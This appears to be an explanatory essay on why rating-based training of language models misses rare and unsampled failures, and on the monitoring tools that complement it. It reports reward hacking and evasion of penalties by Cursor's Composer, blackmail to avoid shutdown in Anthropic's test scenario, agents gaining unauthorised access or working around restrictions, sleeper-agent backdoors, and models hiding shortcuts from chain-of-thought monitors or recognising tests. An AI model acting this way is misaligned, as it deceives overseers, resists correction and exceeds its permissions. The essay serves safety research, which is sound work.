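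The exception was version 12, which left regularity almost unchanged and reduced the amount of use by 2.9%. A reward model based on user conversations had preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with only 43.7% for one based on internal conversations. Meta now treats a large gap between the two as a warning, and aims to keep such preference rates below 65%. This is a sensible guard against over-optimisation, but it protects engagement, which can be a poor measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but a company that measures success by use would miss the problem in either case.

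Other methods learn from what users write next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and a later paper both do this, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for only a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a few words, and the user complains. For each word of the original answer, the method calculates

log P(word, given the complaint) − log P(word, without the complaint).

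Training makes a word less likely if this difference is negative, meaning that the model would have given the word a lower probability had it seen the complaint. Training therefore makes the extra words less likely without necessarily doing the same to "yes", whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines such replies with a user's long-term history to personalise the model. That could make answers more useful, but it also gives the model the kind of personal information that let Williams and colleagues' models single out gullible users.

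Programmers' reactions are probably more reliable than heart reactions, because programmers soon discover whether code works. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and ignored far fewer.

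Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

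Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits. Meta's thumbs-up models were instead biased against clarifying questions, so the side effects of training on user reactions depend heavily on how a company turns them into a reward.

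Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. This is plausible when a programmer asks for an edit and doesn't get one. But real users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the sycophantic model. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result. However, users will also see less of the work that produced that result.

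## Situations missing from the rated sample

Even a company that collects ratings every day rates only a small part of its model's output. In all other cases, the model's behaviour depends on generalisation, which is how far training on some situations changes behaviour in others. Rating more outputs reduces the uncertainty, but for rare faults the number of ratings needed soon becomes impractical.

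### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 outputs, and raters judge 50,000 outputs drawn at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the fault is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 39%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 ratings, or 600,000 if raters recognise the fault only half the time.

Now suppose raters judge 100,000 outputs and find nothing wrong. The true rate p may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

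(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05,

which gives a p of about 3 in 100,000. This is the 95% upper bound. If each output is a whole conversation, up to 30,000 conversations in a billion could contain the fault.

Both calculations hold only if the sample resembles actual use. Suppose that 1% of conversations are very long, and that the fault occurs in 1 of every 100 of these but never in shorter ones. If raters see only the shorter ones, they will never find the fault, however many conversations they judge. Yet a billion conversations will contain 100,000 faulty ones, more than three times the supposed upper bound. If the developer thought to sample long conversations, 300 would give a 95% chance of finding the fault. A random sample of all conversations would have to be a hundred times larger to give the same chance.

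### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this kind in its blog post "Helping people when they need it most" on 26 August 2025. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes its warning that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

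Long conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and a conversation with 300 has a 26% chance. If the rate rises to 1 in 100 after the first 100 replies, the chance for the longer conversation is 88%.

Some requests look harmless unless they are read with earlier messages, which may be in a different conversation. If they are, a rater who judges one conversation at a time would see nothing wrong with answering. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and has trained ChatGPT to use them when a later request might be dangerous. It also trained ChatGPT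 to notice warning signs that build up within a single conversation.

On test conversations designed to be difficult, the share of safe responses in long single conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, it rose by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much risk remains. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

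In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and replies written without them. That is good for ordinary use, but OpenAI could not have learned from ratings of those chats whether the safeguard was working, or even switched on.

### What the lawsuits allege

The blog post appeared the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as their son did.

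OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) recounts that OpenAI also said he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used the product. OpenAI's count and the parents' count could both be accurate. A rater who saw one of those replies would probably have approved it, whatever the rest of the conversation contained.

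Other suits concern the testing itself. In December 2025 an estate sued over a killing and suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that Sam Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft approved a 2024 release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to his father, the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the allegation is right, a safety test that looks for explicit talk of self-harm could easily have missed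 the early conversations, because a question about Aristotle resembles ordinary schoolwork. The plaintiffs in the other two suits allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis.

Tech Justice Law expected the three suits to join a group of cases that the San Francisco Superior Court is handling together. OpenAI's liability was still undecided on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

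Even if the families win, the cases won't show how often such harm occurs, because people who sue are not a random sample of users. But internal records that emerge in court might show how long OpenAI's test conversations were, whether any tester posed as a teenager, and who decided that testing was complete. They might also show whether the tests missed the danger or found it and the company accepted it, which outsiders can't tell from the conversations alone.

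### Adversarial prompts

Most users don't try to make a chatbot misbehave, so a random sample of their prompts contains few attacks. Attackers look for requests unlike the ones that raters saw, because a learned refusal is most likely to fail on those. They can disguise the purpose of a request, surround it with unusual text or spread it over several turns. Developers add known attacks to the training data, as Anthropic did with its red-teamers' conversations in 2022, and attackers then look for new ones.

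The attack success rates OpenAI has published are low, at a few per cent for a known jailbreak against GPT-5 in late 2025 and about 1 in 480 for prompt injections against GPT-6 Astra. These averages describe the risk from one attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 480 chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block an account long before then. But someone who finds an attack that works can reuse and share it, and its success rate may then be far above the average.

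Developers therefore do better to search for attacks than to wait for them to appear in a sample. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The targets were the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. An automated attacker can try far more prompts than raters could read, though it may still miss an approach that a person would think of.

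### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a word, date or other cue that switches on behaviour a model otherwise never shows. If the trigger appears in 1 of every 10 million prompts, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. If it is a string of characters that only one person knows, no realistic sample will include it.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove such behaviour anyway. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. They then applied the standard safety training methods of the time, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they provoked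 bad behaviour and penalised it. This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

If the trigger never appears in training, the model keeps giving good answers and earning good scores, so reinforcement learning does little to change how it would respond to the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates them. But the models that learned from simulated ratings to single out gullible users acquired something similar without anyone planting it.

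Later researchers have looked for planted behaviour inside the model instead of waiting for it to appear in the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained open-weight model with the same neuron before retraining. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including ones with triggers. The comparison requires both versions of the model, and the tests used behaviours that researchers had planted.

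The same study gives a reason for doubt when training seems to have removed something. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to work much like a trigger, suppressing it only when the model detected the subject. A rater who asked the obvious questions would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

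### From chat to work as an agent

Training on conversations may also fail to carry over when a model starts to act on its own. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to recognising forks. A network trained on photographs of ordinary forks will probably recognise another ordinary fork, and most tests check little more than that. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder to recognise. The post treats the step from chatbot to powerful agent as a similarly hard case.

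Anthropic encountered a version of this problem with its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test scenario, the model works as a company's email agent and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later work on the problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than a reward that had accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat-based RLHF, which included no examples of a model using tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what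 it had learned from its pretraining data, where stories about AI often end badly. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new training. This is part of the evidence that the rewards were not to blame. However, the experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence about the rewards for coding and other skills.

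Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
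| Similar temptations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in situations almost identical to the test had surprisingly little effect. Training on much less data, in which a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. The last row suggests that the quality of the reasoning mattered more than the subject. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, while training on near-copies of the test raised the test score but didn't improve behaviour elsewhere by as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained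 on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tried using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the training responses, and this worked even worse than the selection that reached 15%. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was a poor guide to how an agent should behave in these situations. A reward model trained on chat may therefore have the same gap as the policy it is supposed to check, and its scores would not reveal it.

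In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers also added tool descriptions to ordinary chat-based training tasks. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour as an agent improved slightly faster, perhaps because the training looked a little more like agent work.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Seven months after this account appeared, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

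The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious remedy generalised poorly, and they found better ones by trying many datasets and checking the results on a test kept out of training. This shows that good generalisation is possible when developers know which failure they are trying to prevent and can measure it. Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out, including for failures that nobody had thought to measure. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action.

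Such situations arose in 2026. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside company's misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a separate test. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so customers would not meet these conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) nevertheless attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two problems that a perfect score on blackmail had not ruled out.

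OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model also had public instructions for the task that said to post them on an open website. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions blocking its access to the site. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so testing them would not have exposed the weakness.

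OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow their instructions for longer. Long agent runs pose the same problem as long conversations, and in both cases the fix depended on someone seeing the failure first.

### Whether safety tests predict later behaviour

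Developers would worry less about unsampled situations if a model's scores on standard safety tests predicted how it would behave in them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this for one kind of change, further training on user approval. They trained 11 open-weight models with published safety scores on ratings from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful answers. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

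Scores for resistance to jailbreaks had almost no relation to how much harm the models did. The correlations in the three settings were −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21, where −1 would mean that models with safer scores always did less harm. Model size correlated more strongly with harm, but the direction depended on the setting. Larger models did less harm when they acted as therapists (−0.84) and more when they gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

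Sycophancy scores were the main exception. In the advice setting, models that had been less sycophantic before training did much less harm (correlation −0.87), presumably because the harmful strategy there was to work out what the user wanted to hear. In the therapy setting, where the prompt described the user's weaknesses outright, the same scores did not reliably predict harm. These correlations are rough because they come from only eleven models of at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. But to forecast harm from these tests, a developer would have needed to know in advance which harmful strategy the training would reward.

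## Monitoring that does not rely on ratings

Developers can't predict every situation in which a model might go wrong, but they can watch what it does once people are using it, and several tools for this need no ratings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers some of these tools separately from model training, under safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch, and action against accounts.

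### Classifiers on live traffic

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as "allow" and "block". An input classifier checks a prompt before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. Classifiers can examine every message, including those that use newly invented attacks, whereas raters see only a small sample.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers built such a system. They wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content about chemical weapons. A language model turned these lists into thousands of example prompts and answers, and rewrote many of them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained the classifiers on these examples. With each new piece of an answer, the output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so the system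 can cut it off midway.

On 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a language model, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human red-teamers, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much to be useful as a product. The later version was somewhat easier to jailbreak. In a public challenge that lasted about a week, four of 339 participants got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a single method that worked on every question.

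Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 million conversations a day include 100 in which a user seeks help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 95 are real. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would block about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

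Checking flagged conversations a second time improves monitoring and takes little extra computation. If a slower, more careful classifier dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 86 real ones remain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more computation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as the researchers' baseline, in which a large classifier checked every exchange. The new classifiers also check each answer together with the conversation before it, because attackers had beaten the old system with answers that looked harmless in isolation.

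xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that an input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Direct requests are the easy case, though, and xAI says it is interested in making the filter more robust. The model also had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time in another test.

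A classifier can enforce only the rules that someone has written for it, and it may enforce them too broadly, as when Anthropic's classifiers led Claude Fable 5 to refuse nearly all biology questions. It can also miss harm that no rule covers. For example, a list of forbidden chemicals would not flag a reply that wrongly tells someone they were right to miss their sister's wedding. A developer could add a rule against flattery, but applying it would require judging whether the praise was deserved, and the classifier would have no more information about the sister than a rater does.

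### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Clio, a tool Anthropic built to look for patterns across large numbers of conversations without having staff read people's messages.

A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are similar. The model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. Another check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Analysts can then browse the groups, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

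Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations on claude.ai and found that over 10% concerned building websites and mobile apps. When they tested it on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, it recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. They estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, or a twentieth of a cent each. A human preference costs far more but includes a judgement of quality, which a Clio summary lacks.

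Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a rater would have had no reason to object to any of them. Together they showed coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also helped find false alarms from other classifiers, which had flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* discussing combat. Privacy-protecting analysis can also reveal problems that ratings hide. Sharma and colleagues used it to count disempowering conversations, which users tended to rate highly.

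The privacy protections limit what Clio can find. If a fault affects 1 conversation in 100,000, a million conversations contain about ten examples, probably scattered among several groups or in one small enough for Clio to discard. A summary can also leave out the important detail. If someone slowly comes to believe over a month of conversations that life is not worth living, Clio might summarize those conversations as "discussion of Greek philosophy". Clio also works on stored conversations, so analysts can notice a pattern only after the people affected have received their answers.

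### Monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have a second language model read these steps, the first model's commands and its final answer, then give the whole run a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can stop the run or send it to a person. This check covers the steps and commands, which raters miss if they see only the final answer.

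In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI monitored a model that was learning to write code. The model was supposed to make a program pass a set of tests, but it had found ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the most systematic cheating. When it could also read the model's reasoning, it caught 95%. The model often stated its plan outright, so the monitor could be a weaker model than the one it was checking.

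A model's written reasoning is informative partly because the model needs it. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this an opportunity for safety but a fragile one. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the monitor has no reasoning to check.

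Some recent models are already harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to press reports relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. Models also differ in how far they can shape their written reasoning on request. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody had measured the ability when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

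A model can also make a false report without any revealing reasoning. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models which misrepresented their work had often written nothing more telling than "Let me summarize what I've done," which gave a monitor no plan to deceive to find. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The false reports may therefore come from a general tendency to fill gaps with something plausible. A monitor could still catch them by comparing the report with the record of what the tools returned, but this is slower than looking for incriminating sentences. Monitors have also missed poor work by models.

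Reasoning monitors raise false alarms too. A model may consider a shortcut, reject it and solve the problem properly, and a monitor that reacts to the mention of the shortcut will flag this honest run. Monitoring long agent runs also takes a lot of compute, since the monitor may have to read hours of reasoning to check a three-line report.

### The accident at Google

When a monitor catches a model cheating, an obvious next step is to penalise the model for what the monitor found. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did something similar by accident, applying a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.

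According to the full safety report, which Cheng quotes, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, although anyone watching only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose a batch of tasks contained 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as their outward signs did, a similar batch at the end would contain 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by about a tenth. The use of words about cheating fell much more than that, which suggests that the model used fewer of those words even when it did mention a shortcut.

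This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other training. But the cause is fairly clear, because talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning.

The formula for the best policy under RLHF shows why such a penalty can backfire. Suppose that on tasks too hard to solve properly, a model makes an honest attempt 60% of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning 36%, and takes a shortcut without mentioning it 4%. An honest attempt scores 0 because it fails the tests. A shortcut passes and scores 1, but the monitor subtracts 2 if the reasoning mentions it. As before, a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

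| Training | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| β = 1 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| β = 0.2 | 9% | under 0.1% | 91% |

With gentle optimisation, the penalty reduces shortcuts from 40% to 29% of attempts. With strong optimisation, the model nearly always cheats, with almost no mention of it. The monitor would raise the fewest alarms in the last row, where the model behaves worst. *CoT Monitoring* found the same sequence in real training. Adding the monitor to the reward at first made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much optimisation it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating at a significant rate.

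This is why developers often keep a monitoring signal out of training. Google gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The blogger thezvi goes further in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Under this policy, developers cannot train on a signal that could improve the model in the short run, so the model may keep some bad behaviour for longer. *CoT Monitoring* calls this drawback a monitorability tax. Developers can still fix the task that made cheating possible, or reward the correct result more accurately, without training the model to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning.

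Excluding the reasoning from the reward may not protect it completely. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues penalised only a model's final output, and the reasoning could still become less revealing. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too, since the same network produces both. Harmless-looking reasoning also tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training reinforces it. This matters for RLHF because raters routinely penalise outputs. Google's comparison run showed no such spillover, at least in how often the model mentioned shortcuts.

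Developers can also apply some of this pressure by hand if they retrain a model until the monitor stops raising alarms. This selects for models that avoid detection as well as models that behave well. The effect should be much weaker than that of directly penalising the model for triggering the monitor, because the team makes only a few choices, compared with the thousands of updates in reinforcement learning.

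### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, whether or not it writes its reasoning down. Lindsey therefore argues that monitoring activations has become more urgent as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of small classifier that Wen and colleagues tried without success on their RLHF-trained model. Researchers train it to distinguish labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, by the model's activations. Running it takes very little extra compute, since the main model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined probes with ordinary classifiers, which improved resistance to jailbreaks and reduced the compute needed.

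Probes have the same trouble with unfamiliar situations as reward models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing designs worked poorly when inputs changed from short to long. They developed new designs that handled the change better, and Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini to detect misuse. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, so its builders have to suspect a problem before they can train a probe to find it.

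A newer kind of tool turns activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to contain information about what the activation represents. Nobody has to label examples or decide beforehand what to look for.

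Anthropic used these tools to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, raters will approve of its answers and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors tried to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and those with the new tools did better than those without.

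The descriptions can be wrong, however. Training rewards them for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being faithful or even readable. A description could contain an invented detail as long as the second copy ignored it, and readers find it hard to disbelieve a plausible sentence about a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods, and every alarm needs similar extra work.

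In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because nobody yet knows how much of a model's activity the descriptions leave out. The lesson from Google's accident probably applies here too, since a developer who penalised a model for what a probe detected might teach it to represent the same thing in a form the probe misses.

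### Outside evaluators

The company that sells the model owns all the tools described so far and decides how to respond to their warnings. OpenAI, for example, launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. Outside evaluators can examine both the model and decisions like this one.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a model can mislead a test, and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto, although Anthropic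 can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

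METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement shows what these terms mean in practice. It covers how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so it contains little about harm to users, but a report on safety failures could face the same restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

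METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers so know roughly how much is missing, which is better than an unmarked omission. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

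Evaluators are also slow. A single question about one company took more than half a year of one person's work, and a company can change its models several times before such a report appears. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would at least save evaluators from starting over with each new model. Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because they may behave as well for an outside evaluator as they do for a rater.

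### Incident reports and real outcomes

After something goes wrong and someone notices, investigators reconstruct the event from logs, and the company or an outside body publishes an incident report on what happened and what it has changed. Investigators can trace the consequences as far as the records go, whereas raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

The four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests were discovered this way. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had described changes to its security and training and said it was planning an independent review with METR. In October it published a further report on unintended actions during evaluations and its own use of Claude. Tools for reading a model's internal activity help with such investigations, which often depend on finding out what the model was responding to when it acted.

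Incident reports can show that a fault exists but are a poor guide to how common it is, since four incidents might have come from five risky runs or five million. They also over-represent harm that somebody notices and is willing to admit, so a computer break-in is far more likely to appear than a friendship that ended on a chatbot's advice. Under Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams would report incidents themselves and track how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. This would make some of the reporting less dependent on the company's willingness to disclose incidents, and could supply some of the missing totals, at least for agents working inside Anthropic.

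To learn about ordinary users, researchers have to follow them over time. In the OpenAI and Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes, 981 people used the chatbot for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, dependence and their social lives. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but could not assign them to be heavy users, so it remains unclear whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

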